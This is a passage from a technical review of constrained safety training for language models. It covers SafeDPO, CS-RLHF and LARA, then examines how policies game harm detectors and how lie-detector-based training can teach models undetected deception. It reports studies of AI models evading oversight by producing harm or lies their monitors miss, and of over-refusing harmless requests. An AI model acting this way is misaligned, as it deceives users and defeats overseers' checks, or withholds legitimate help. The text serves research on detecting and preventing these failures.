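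| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

With 200 responses per model, the differences between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF are too small to be meaningful, so SafeDPO matched a method that needs much more computation. But human annotators judged that both models had lost a great deal of helpfulness. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful model, and Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 gives answers higher helpfulness scores because they are safer.

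The evaluation also used XSTest, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts, as judged by GPT-5.1, while Safe RLHF gave harmful answers to 15.5% of them. However, SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. A baseline that only removed training pairs whose preferred response was unsafe gave safe answers to 26.5% of the unsafe prompts, so most of the benefit comes from training against unsafe responses.

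Training on a fixed set of pairs can also cause overfitting. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this as a severe problem for safety training with DPO and attribute it to models learning the preferred and rejected responses unequally well.

A developer who wants to trade some harm for quality needs a λ, and Du and colleagues bring one back in. Their method, primal-dual DPO, first trains a model with DPO on helpfulness preferences, so that its log ratios stand in for quality. It then trains the policy on pairs in which annotators marked the more harmful response, using the relation

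cost gap = (quality gap − β · log-ratio gap) / λ

Suppose annotators judge answer A more harmful than answer B 82% of the time, which implies a cost gap of 1.5, and the helpfulness model scores A 1 point higher than B. With λ = 2, training should bring β times the policy's log-ratio gap to 1 − 2 × 1.5 = −2, which favours B.

The full algorithm repeats this for each new λ. Between rounds, people label responses from the current policy as safe or unsafe, and the algorithm updates λ based on those labels. Du and colleagues prove that the average cost approaches the limit, provided that the preference data covers the responses that matter. But the guarantee is for a policy picked at random from all the rounds, the same weakness that averages have in joint training.

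The experiments used two simplified versions of the method. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the designer must again choose the weight by hand. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2, scores its responses with an existing cost model and adjusts λ. This took less than an hour of extra training and improved the results considerably, but it gives up the advantage of not needing samples or a cost model.

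On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, both versions had better quality and cost scores than every other method tested. On the test prompts released with Safe RLHF, both did worse than the third-round Safe RLHF model.

### A penalty only above the limit

Developers who already have PPO working can keep it and stop adjusting λ. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* introduces a method called CS-RLHF, which maximises

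E[R] − w · max(E[C] − d, 0)

with a fixed weight w, plus the usual KL penalty. Unlike RePO, which sets negative costs to zero for each response, CS-RLHF takes the average first and applies the maximum afterwards. Refusals can therefore still offset harm if costs can be negative. CS-RLHF avoids this by using a classifier whose scores run from 0 to 1.

The kink at d makes the weight much easier to choose. In the earlier three-response example with a 10% limit, slightly relaxing the limit improves the objective at a rate of 2.88. If w is higher than that, exceeding the limit increases the penalty by more than it improves the objective. The penalty is zero below the limit, so it does not push the policy any further below it. The table compares the share of full answers under an ordinary fixed penalty and under one that applies only above the limit.

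| Weight | Ordinary penalty | Penalty only above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| 2.88 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10.0% |

Such a penalty is called exact in optimisation theory because a finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. Any weight above the true multiplier works, so a rough upper bound on it is enough. In this example, the earlier bound of 3.93 would justify a weight of 4. An exact penalty also works without a KL penalty, where no ordinary fixed weight could single out the policy that gives the full answer 10% of the time. There, each extra percentage point of full answers adds 0.01 to expected quality, so any weight above 1 keeps the policy at the limit.

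The sudden change at d can be a nuisance in practice. The whole penalty switches on when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit and off when it falls below, so noise in the batches can switch it repeatedly.

The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem in the paper. If every quality score has absolute value at most R_max, and w is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε and scores at least as high on quality as the best policy within the limit. In the example, R_max is 2, so by the theorem a weight of 200 is enough to keep the violation to at most 0.01. This weight is far larger than necessary because the theorem doesn't use the true multiplier.

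The proof also implicitly assumes that quality scores can't be negative. Suppose a harmful answer has quality 1 and cost 1, a safe one has quality −1 and cost 0, and the limit is 0. For ε = 0.6, the theorem requires a weight of about 1.67. With that weight, the harmful answer scores 1 − 1.67 = −0.67 and the safe one scores −1, so the best policy always gives the harmful answer and exceeds the limit by 1, which is more than ε. Doubling the required weight to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof.

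In practice, CS-RLHF uses a fixed weight chosen by experiment rather than calculated from R_max. The largest weight compared in the paper was 30. Even at that weight, if quality scores ranged from 0 to 15, the theorem would allow the average cost to exceed the limit by 0.5 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty and applies to the exact best policy, which training may not reach.

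Most importantly, CS-RLHF limits the detector's average score, and the paper acknowledges that this doesn't enforce safety on each response. The detector, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 2,500 labelled examples, classified 898 of 1,000 CS-RLHF responses as safe. Human experts judged 56 of those 898 (6.2%) unsafe. A policy could therefore satisfy the detector on every response and still produce unsafe responses fairly often.

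The paper adds that an ordinary Lagrangian penalty can't provide such a guarantee. Kim and colleagues prove something close to it, however. If the cost is a flag and the reference policy gives safe responses at least a share s of the time on every prompt, an ordinary fixed weight keeps the harmful share on each prompt below ε once it reaches

(R_max − R_min) + β ln((1 − s)/s) + β ln((1 − ε)/ε)

where R_min and R_max are now the lowest and highest quality scores. In the three-response example, s is 2/3, and a weight of 3.5 is enough to keep full answers below 10%. This guarantee covers every prompt separately, though the policy may give up more quality than it has to.

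Human judges compared responses from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They preferred CS-RLHF for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times. For helpfulness, the counts were 602 and 503. But CS-RLHF changed both the penalty and the detector, and the paper leaves separating their effects to future work. The paper also reports that CS-RLHF answered 106 of 120 jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, but CS-RLHF's own detector judged those responses.

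### Choosing among samples

LARA leaves the model unchanged. Chittepu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts and searched for λ as Huang and colleagues had. For each new prompt, the model writes 20 responses, and LARA returns the one with the highest R − λC. Generating each answer therefore takes 20 times as much compute, and both scoring models have to run on all 20 responses.

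The search for λ also gives early warning of an infeasible limit. The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Threshold d | λ | Average cost of the chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None | Infeasible |

Tightening the cost limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises λ tenfold but hardly lowers the average cost. Picking from 20 samples can't make any response more than 20 times as likely as under the reference policy. If the model refuses a dangerous request only 1% of the time, 82% of sets of 20 responses will contain no refusal. A limit that LARA can't meet may therefore still be feasible for a method that trains the model.

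On 1,024 test prompts, scoring models rated LARA's answers more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best overall balance by both the scoring models' and GPT-4o-mini's ratings. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed little between LARA with λ = 0.6, with λ = 2 and with λ = 0, which ignores safety. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That may be part of the reason, but a higher λ may also have mostly improved the detector's score without making the answers much safer.

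A system that checks every response before sending it can apply a limit to each response instead of only to the average. It could sample several responses, discard those the detector flags, return the best of the rest, and refuse if none remain, though unsafe responses that the detector misses would still get through. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes a similar rule that chooses among 10 samples, with a heavy penalty on each one that exceeds the limit, and reports that more than 90% of the chosen responses were safe.

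### Choosing a method

The results for these methods are less independent than the number of papers suggests. Huang, Zhang, Kim, Du and their colleagues all started from Alpaca-7B, used preference data from the Safe RLHF project, and evaluated their results with that project's quality and cost models. In Huang's and Zhang's experiments, the models that scored the final policies had also guided training. LARA used different base models, but it trained its scoring models on related data and evaluated the results with the project's models. CS-RLHF trained its own detector but took some of its prompts from the same project. If the shared data or cost models miss some kinds of harm, several methods could look safer than they are. The human evaluations of SafeDPO and CS-RLHF are the best protection against this, but neither compared the methods in this section with one another.

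The table is therefore based mainly on what each method requires, and less on small differences in reported scores.

| Situation | Better choice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| There are trusted quality and cost models, and the reference policy often gives safe answers | Solve for λ, then train once (MoCAN) | The trained model may miss the limit |
| The model trained that way misses the limit | Update λ between rounds of training | Each update needs thousands of new responses |
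| There are only labelled pairs, and no harmful answer is acceptable | SafeDPO | More refusals of harmless requests |
| There are only preference pairs, and some harm is acceptable in exchange for quality | Primal-dual DPO with a fixed λ | Someone has to choose λ by hand |
| PPO works, but λ keeps oscillating | A fixed penalty above the limit | The weight must exceed an unknown multiplier |
| Nobody can retrain the model, or the limit changes often | LARA | Each answer takes about 20 times as much generation |

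## When a policy meets the limit on the detector but not in fact

All of these methods measure harm with the detector, so any of them can produce a policy that meets the threshold d according to the detector while the real rate of harm stays above d. This is gaming the constraint, and the model need not intend it. It requires that the detector miss some harmful responses, that the quality proxy score those responses above safe ones, and that training be able to reach them, usually because the reference policy already produces them occasionally.

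Training can increase undetected harm when the proxy favours a kind of harm that the detector misses. If the proxy scores that harm poorly, nothing in the objective makes it more common, and if the detector always catches it, the multiplier λ can hold it down. The harm also has to appear in the training samples, and a run that samples 100,000 responses will probably never include an answer that the reference policy gives once in ten million.

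### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives safe answers 50% of the time, harmful answers that the detector flags 45%, and harmful answers that it misses 5%. The proxy scores safe answers 1 and harmful ones 2. Each flagged answer counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, and the average must not exceed the limit d = 0.10. The table gives the best policy within the limit at several strengths of the KL penalty. The last column gives the λ that the limit would require if the reference policy never gave unflagged harmful answers.

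| Policy | Safe | Flagged harm | Unflagged harm | Real harm | λ | λ with no unflagged harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 45% | 5% | 50% | – | – |
| β = 1 | 70.8% | 10% | 19.2% | 29% | 2.85 | 3.09 |
| β = 0.25 | 13.9% | 10% | 76.1% | 86% | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| β = 0.25, d = 0.01 | 15.3% | 1% | 83.7% | 85% | 1.66 | 2.12 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.04% | 10% | 89.96% | 99.96% | 0.44 | 1.21 |

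With d = 0.10, the flagged rate is 10% at every β, while the real harm rate ranges from 29% to nearly 100%. Below a β of about 0.48, training makes the model more harmful, even though the flagged rate falls from 45% to 10%.

The formula for the best policy explains why. Unflagged harmful answers and safe answers both have a cost of zero, so λ drops out of the ratio between their probabilities. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, derives the general form of this ratio, which here is:

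unflagged harm / safe = (0.05/0.50) · e^(1/β)

This ratio is 0.27 at β = 1 and 5.5 at β = 0.25. The limit fixes the flagged share at 10%, and the ratio determines how the other 90% is divided.

A larger λ therefore does not penalize unflagged harm. At β = 0.25, tightening the limit from 10% to 1% raises λ from 1.06 to 1.66 and cuts flagged harm by 9 percentage points, but unflagged harm rises by 7.6 points, so real harm falls only from 86% to 85%.

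These figures assume that training finds the exact best policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with the largest reward gain possible at each KL distance, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter one for safety. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of that maximum, so a real run may exploit the detector's misses less than the table suggests. Picking the best of many samples came close to the maximum, so sampling methods such as LARA are also efficient at finding the detector's misses. With 20 samples per prompt and any positive λ, LARA would return an unflagged harmful answer 64% of the time in this example, without any training.

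### What a good correlation guarantees

Before training, the detector's flags in the example have a correlation of 0.90 with real harm on the reference policy's responses. On the responses of the policy trained at β = 0.25, the correlation is only 0.13.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. A proxy counts as reasonable if it correlates with the true objective on the reference policy's behaviour, and reward hacking occurs if training on that proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true objective than the reference policy. In one of their simulations, a few automated cars were trained to ease traffic, with average speed as the proxy. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely but prevented the cars behind them from getting on.

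By that definition, the policy at β = 0.25 is hacking the detector, but the policy at β = 1 is not, because real harm fell from 50% to 29%. A rate of 29% would still be too high for a designer who asked for 10%. Laidlaw and colleagues also say that constrained reinforcement learning only shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

A correlation does guarantee something if the policy stays close to the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove that

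true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

Here r is the correlation under the reference policy, and g is the gain on the proxy. Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. The distance χ² is the sum of π²/π_ref over all responses, minus 1.

In the example, r = 0.90 and the fall in the flagged rate gives g = 0.70. At β = 1, χ² is 0.76, and the formula guarantees that real harm is at most 29%. At β = 0.25, χ² is 10.6, and the bound rises to 86%. Real harm equals the bound in both cases, so the example is the worst case for a detector with that correlation, and no better guarantee is possible from the correlation and the distance alone.

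The same paper trains policies to do well against the worst true objective that fits the measured correlation. In five simulated environments, this gave better worst-case results than the method in *Correlated Proxies*.

### What a stronger KL penalty can do

Raising β sharply weakens the pull. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage from proxy errors depends on e^(error/β), so halving β squares that factor. In the example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises e^(1/β) from 2.7 to 7.4.

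But the KL penalty can't remove harm that the reference policy already produces. However large β becomes, unflagged harm stays at least a tenth as common as safe answers, so real harm is at least 18% under a 10% limit. Without a KL penalty, every optimal policy in the example gives only harmful answers. Recent training runs without the penalty include those for GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

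The KL penalty also fails if the quality proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score at almost no KL distance from the reference policy, while being no more useful than it.

Suppose one response has a reference probability of one in a million and a mistaken quality score of 1,000, while ordinary responses score 1. Giving that response 1% of the time adds about 10 points to average quality and only 0.08 to the KL distance. Capping quality scores at 5 prevents this by reducing the gain to 0.04 points, which is less than the KL penalty at β = 1.

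Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the larger with 7 billion parameters, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty keeps improving the true result. However, the errors in the worked example depend on quality, because the proxy overrates harmful answers in particular. They warn that light tails may not be enough in such cases. If true quality is normally distributed and the proxy has errors only for responses of middling quality, selecting for ever higher proxy scores can bring average quality back to where it started, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

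Laidlaw and colleagues propose penalising χ² instead of the KL distance, because χ² grows much faster when a rare response becomes common. Between β = 1 and β = 0.25 in the example, the KL distance grows fivefold and χ² fourteenfold. They tested this on a language model, using a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. The best χ² penalty reached 16.94 and the best KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds for the KL runs.

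Methods that train on fixed pairs, such as DPO, can also leave unlabelled answers unconstrained. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset with a single pair, in which annotators preferred answer a to answer b. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy never gives b, no matter how often it gives a third answer, c, that nobody labelled. If c is harmful, the data contain no safety label to discourage it. Adding a term that rewards imitating the preferred answers fixes this by raising the probability of a.

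### Closing the route and removing the pull

A better detector reduces real harm, but the improvement has to be large. If the detector in the example missed 1% of the reference policy's harmful answers instead of 10%, 42% of responses at β = 0.25 would still be harmful. To keep unflagged harm to 1% of responses, the detector could miss only about one in 4,900 harmful answers.

Designers can estimate the danger before training by labeling a sample of the reference policy's responses and weighting each one by e^((R − λC)/β), as the one-shot methods do to find λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest the same kind of reweighting for comparing reward models. In the example, 1,000 responses would include about 50 unflagged harmful ones, enough to predict the 86% to within a few percentage points. But a kind of harm that appears once in 10,000 responses would probably be missing from the sample.

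Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show how much depends on which responses people label. They asked a language model trivia questions after the user had said they believed a wrong answer. The model could give only that answer or the correct one, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, but optimising against the judge at the equivalent of β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%.

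They then corrected the judge on every answer they had labelled. After 256 labels on the original model's ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels went to correct answers. They also sampled answers from what they call the envelope, which starts from the model optimised against the flawed judge and gives extra weight to that model's rarer outputs. With 256 labels on these answers, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

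In a more realistic test, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded completeness, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, used them to rewrite the judge's rubric, and trained against the new judge.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
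|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labelled notes from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labelled notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

A stronger language model scored the notes' quality and flagged the invented findings, so neither column reflects a doctor's judgement. The equivalent for a safety detector would be to train a disposable policy against the current signals, have people label its outputs, retrain the detector on those labels, and start again from the reference policy.

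Combining several detectors can still leave the errors they share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging many reward models removes only their independent errors.

Such shared errors are common in safety classifiers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and made no confident false alarms. Two open guard models each missed about half of those 30, compared with about 3 if their errors had been independent of Jev's.

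The remaining remedy is a quality proxy that doesn't score harmful answers above safe ones. If the proxy in the example scored them equally, real harm would be 18% at any β. Better detection can't substitute for this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders, describes training on medical rubrics with a weak judge. Of the criteria that this judge newly credited, 39% were mistakes at first and 65% later on. This trend didn't appear with a strong judge, but that judge was correctly applying a flawed rubric, and judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers to the trained model's on 78.4% of prompts.

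On harmful prompts, Lee and colleagues rewarded their policies only for a low probability of harm, with no score for quality. As measured by a separate guard model, the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability in this way, and the fall was statistically significant in 7. These misses still made up a growing share of the remaining harm in most runs, because they fell more slowly than the harm that Jev could detect.

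Confidently missed harm rose in both runs when a reward of 1 or 0 replaced the detector's probability, perhaps for the same reason as in the worked example. There, with equal quality scores, total harm falls from 50% to 18%, but unflagged harm rises from 5% to 8% because the policy shifts probability from flagged answers to all unflagged ones in proportion. A reward of 1 or 0 likewise scores a missed harmful answer the same as a safe one, while a probability may still score the missed answer slightly worse. Missed harm can therefore rise while total harm falls, so an evaluation should report both.

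### The opposite failure

False alarms can lead a policy to meet the limit by refusing harmless requests. This is more likely when a proxy undervalues what the user loses from a refusal.

Suppose the detector wrongly flags the full answer to a question about picking a lock, and the reference policy answers half the time and refuses half the time. The answer is worth 5 points more to the user than a refusal, but only 1 point more under the proxy. Harmful prompts elsewhere have raised λ to 1.55, and β is 0.25. After the penalty, the answer scores 0.55 less than the refusal, so the policy gives it only 10% of the time. With an accurate proxy, the answer would score 3.45 more and the policy would almost always give it.

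*Certifiable Safe RLHF* attributes some of these false alarms to how Dai and colleagues trained their cost model. When annotators compare two harmless responses, the model has to give one a higher cost, and terms such as "lock picking" or "dangerous" can then raise the cost of a benign answer. The safety labels push both costs below zero, which should limit this effect, but a constraint on average cost still penalises the benign answer relative to a blander one.

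Unlike unflagged harm, these refusals change with λ. A looser limit lowers λ and restores some of the refused answers, but it also lets in more flagged harm. Correcting the false alarms or the quality proxy avoids that trade-off. Lambert adds that the accepted remedy for excessive refusals is to change the training data, and that refusals are much harder to remove from a model that has already been trained extensively.

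### Checking a finished run

Fresh human labels on unflagged responses can reveal a falling TPR, and they are also the most direct check for gaming. In the worked example, about 9 of every 100 unflagged responses from the reference policy are harmful, compared with 21 after training at β = 1 and 85 after training at β = 0.25. If labellers have time for only a few responses, they should start with the unflagged ones with the highest quality scores on dangerous prompts, because training pushes the policy toward these.

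A second detector costs less and can run throughout training, as long as its outputs don't affect the policy, the multiplier or the choice of checkpoint. Lambert describes an early version in which researchers split their preference data in half and trained two reward models, one for training and one for testing. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model stopped carrying over to the test one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three frontier models from different developers as its reference and credited a response only when all three agreed. It treats the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge, but not as the truth.

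A high reading on the second detector is more informative than a low one. Suppose it catches 90% of the harm that the first detector flags. At β = 0.25 in the example, it would flag 77% of responses if it also caught 90% of the harm that the first detector misses, 47% if it caught half, and 17% if it caught a tenth. The last case is realistic. Lee and colleagues had people label late training responses, found 10 harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed, and gave them to other language-model judges, including frontier models. No judge caught more than one. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar problem in creative writing, where policies trained against reasoning judges produced text that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

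To catch the opposite failure, evaluators should measure the refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous and have people compare the policy's answers with the reference policy's. The quality proxy can't replace the human comparison, because part of the problem is that it undervalues answers to these prompts.

A low multiplier λ can mean that meeting the limit reduced quality only slightly, or that the detector is missing harm. At β = 0.1 in the example, λ settles at 0.44, when the limit would require 1.21 if there were no unflagged harm. But λ would also settle near 0.44 if harmful answers scored only 0.23 points above safe ones and the detector caught them all, and real harm would then be 10%. Estimating λ from the reference policy's responses before training doesn't separate the two cases, because the estimate already includes the unflagged responses and would also come out at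 0.44.

The course of λ over time is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose there is no KL penalty, and each update raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score is above the average. To hold the flagged share at 10%, λ must bring flagged answers down to the average score, which gives

λ = 1 − u/0.9

where u is the share of unflagged harm. As u grows from 10% to 80%, λ falls from 0.89 to 0.11 while the flagged rate stays at its limit and the quality score climbs. But λ would fall in the same way if the policy were learning to write safe answers that the proxy rates almost as highly as harmful ones. A falling λ is therefore a reason to label more responses. The table shows how the checks combine.

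| What the run shows | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| λ falls, the flagged rate stays at the limit, and labellers find little unflagged harm | The policy has found safe answers that the proxy rates highly | Check quality on harmless prompts |
| λ falls, the flagged rate stays at the limit, and labellers find much more unflagged harm than before training | Gaming | Retrain the detector on the new responses and restart from the reference policy |
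| The training detector's reading is steady but the second detector's rises | Gaming, or false alarms by the second detector on a new style of answer | Label the responses on which the detectors disagree |
| λ is high, refusals of harmless requests rise, and most flagged responses are harmless | False alarms, or a proxy that undervalues the lost answers | Correct the detector, the threshold or the proxy |
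| λ is zero and the flagged rate is well below the limit | The limit is loose, or the policy has moved to harm that the detector misses | Label unflagged responses to dangerous prompts |

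## What experiments on training with detectors found

The most direct experiments on training with a detector use a lie detector to influence which answers the training labels favour. They measure how often the trained policy gives deceptive answers that the detector misses, and how that rate depends on the detector, the KL penalty and the training algorithm. They keep the penalty for a detected lie fixed throughout training and don't impose a constraint, so they can't show whether a learned multiplier λ settles or whether a policy finishes at its threshold d.

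In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave a reward of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a detected lie. These rewards equal R − λC if the quality proxy R is 2 for lies and 1 for truthful answers, C is 1 for detected lies and 0 otherwise, and λ is fixed at 3. The worked example in the previous section used the same quality scores, and its ratio of unflagged harm to safe answers didn't depend on λ. The conditions that favour undetected lies should therefore be much the same with a learned multiplier.

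The exact rates may not carry over to a constrained run, which applies the detector to every response the policy writes. Cundy and Gleave applied it only to a fixed dataset, and the policy learned about the detector's outputs indirectly. The dataset also has no measure of how useful an answer is, so the experiments can't show how much quality a policy loses in becoming honest.

### A lie detector that shapes the labels

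The method, SOLiD (Scalable Oversight via Lie Detector), assumes that most labellers are cheap and prefer a plausible lie to the truth when they don't recognise the lie. A few expensive labellers do recognise lies and prefer the truth. The detector selects answers for the expensive labellers to review.

Cundy and Gleave used language models to write DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each example contains background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it.

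The detector was a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 5% of the examples with their true labels. Moving its cut-off changed the true positive rate (TPR). For every remaining pair, Cundy and Gleave simulated the labellers by picking the preferred answer at random, with probabilities set by the rewards. An undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time. By their formula, a detected lie should have beaten the truth 12% of the time, but the paper gives 5%.

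They then trained policies with either GRPO or DPO. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the preferences and used it to score the policy's own answers. For DPO, they trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. GPT-4o judged the finished policies' answers to new questions, and in a check it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

If a policy couldn't tell which lies the detector would catch, it should become honest once the detector's true positive rate (TPR) exceeds one third. Above that rate, a random lie earns an average reward of 2 − 3 · TPR, which is less than the reward of 1 for telling the truth. At a TPR of 70%, the average lie earns −0.1.

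### True positive rate, KL penalty and algorithm

GRPO policies kept lying when the detector's true positive rate was well above one third, so training must have favoured the lies that the detector missed. The table shows three policies whose answers Cundy and Gleave examined in detail.

| Training method | Detector's TPR during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
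| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

For comparison, the original Llama model gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, partly because in some of the backgrounds outsiders are forcing the assistant to lie.

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% once the TPR fell below about 75%, although an appendix to the same paper puts the switch nearer 60%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as the TPR fell and stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates. Both methods used the same labelled pairs. Cundy and Gleave think GRPO did worse because it samples several answers to each question and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, while DPO trains on only one fixed pair per question and has little chance to learn which lies the detector misses.

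The KL penalty coefficient β made a large difference when the detector was weak. At a TPR of about 70%, policies trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. At a TPR of about 90%, β mattered much less, and with DPO, deception stayed below 10% even when β was very small. The other experiments used β = 0.1.

Surprisingly, a TPR of 90% or 95% was high enough. Suppose the reference policy lies 10% of the time and the detector misses 5% of those lies, so 0.5% of its answers are undetected lies and 90% are truthful. By the formula for the best policy, training at β = 0.1 multiplies the ratio of undetected lies to truthful answers by e^10, about 22,000, so more than 99% of the final answers would be undetected lies. The actual policy at a TPR of 95% gave deceptive answers 8% of the time.

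The reward model probably accounts for much of the difference. GRPO could exploit the detector's misses only if the reward model had learned to recognise them, and a good detector leaves few examples to learn from. Cundy and Gleave tested this with a second reward model, trained on the exact rewards instead of noisy preferences. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies at a TPR of 70%, and about 35% at a TPR of 88%. With this more capable reward model, policies became honest only above a TPR of about 75%, compared with about 60% for the ordinary one. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this is the whole explanation, because deception fell from about 90% to 25% between TPRs of 70% and 88%, much more than recognition did.

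A constrained run has no such buffer, because the detector's output sets the cost of each response. A true positive rate of 90% may therefore protect a constrained run less than it protected these policies.

The probe caught about 91% of lies while flagging 1% of truthful answers, but to catch more than 99% of lies it had to flag more than 10% of truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave question whether developers of the largest models can use a strong KL penalty, since training for reasoning uses ever smaller values of β. Their policies also started from a model that its developers had already trained to be honest, and a different starting model could give different rates.

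The detector remained useful after training, even on the policy trained at a TPR of 57%. Many of that policy's deceptive answers scored below the cut-off but well above typical truthful answers, so a lower cut-off would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

### Larger models

The activations of larger models separate truthful from deceptive answers more clearly, which helps the detector, but larger reward models and policies may also be better at finding deceptive answers that it misses. Cundy and Gleave saw no clear trend between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

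In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. At detection rates of 80% or more, undetected deception was less common in larger models of both families. At a detection rate of 99%, it fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was noisier at lower detection rates, especially for Qwen.

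The better detectors don't obviously explain this improvement. At a fixed true positive rate, a better detector mainly raises fewer false alarms, and in SOLiD the expensive labellers correct false alarms anyway. Perhaps the lies that a large model's detector misses have less in common with each other, which would make them harder for a reward model to learn.

If the detector had kept its TPR of 99% on the trained policy's answers, at most 1% of those answers would have been undetected lies, even if the policy had lied every time. An undetected-lie rate of 14% implies that the TPR on those answers was at most 86%, and a rate of 34% implies at most 66%, unless errors by the judge inflated the figures. This is direct evidence that a TPR measured before training can greatly overstate the TPR after training.

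### Moving the detector to new data

Developers who have no labelled lies for the task they care about have to train the detector on other data. To test how well this works, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one detector on the MASK dataset and another on TrueFalseFacts, then used both to flag lies in DolusChat. The table shows how many truthful answers each detector flagged when its cut-off was set to catch 90% of the lies.

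| Detector's training data | False positive rate, Llama | False positive rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 67% |
| TrueFalseFacts | 14% | 43% |

The transferred detectors left about as much deception undetected as the original ones, so the only harm from transfer was more false alarms. Out of 60,000 truthful answers, the Llama detector trained on DolusChat would send 180 for expensive review, and the one trained on TrueFalseFacts would send 8,400. The Qwen detector trained on MASK would send about 40,000, which removes most of the reason for having a detector.

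The comparison is more favourable to transferred detectors than real use would be. Setting the cut-off to catch 90% of lies on the new data requires labelled lies from that data. A developer in this position lacks those labels, so the TPR would be unknown too.

A similar problem arose when Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on text by other language models and then applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own answers. At high detection rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers. Training the detector on the model's own answers reduced the problem. They conclude that matching the detector's training data to the fine-tuning data matters more than any other choice.

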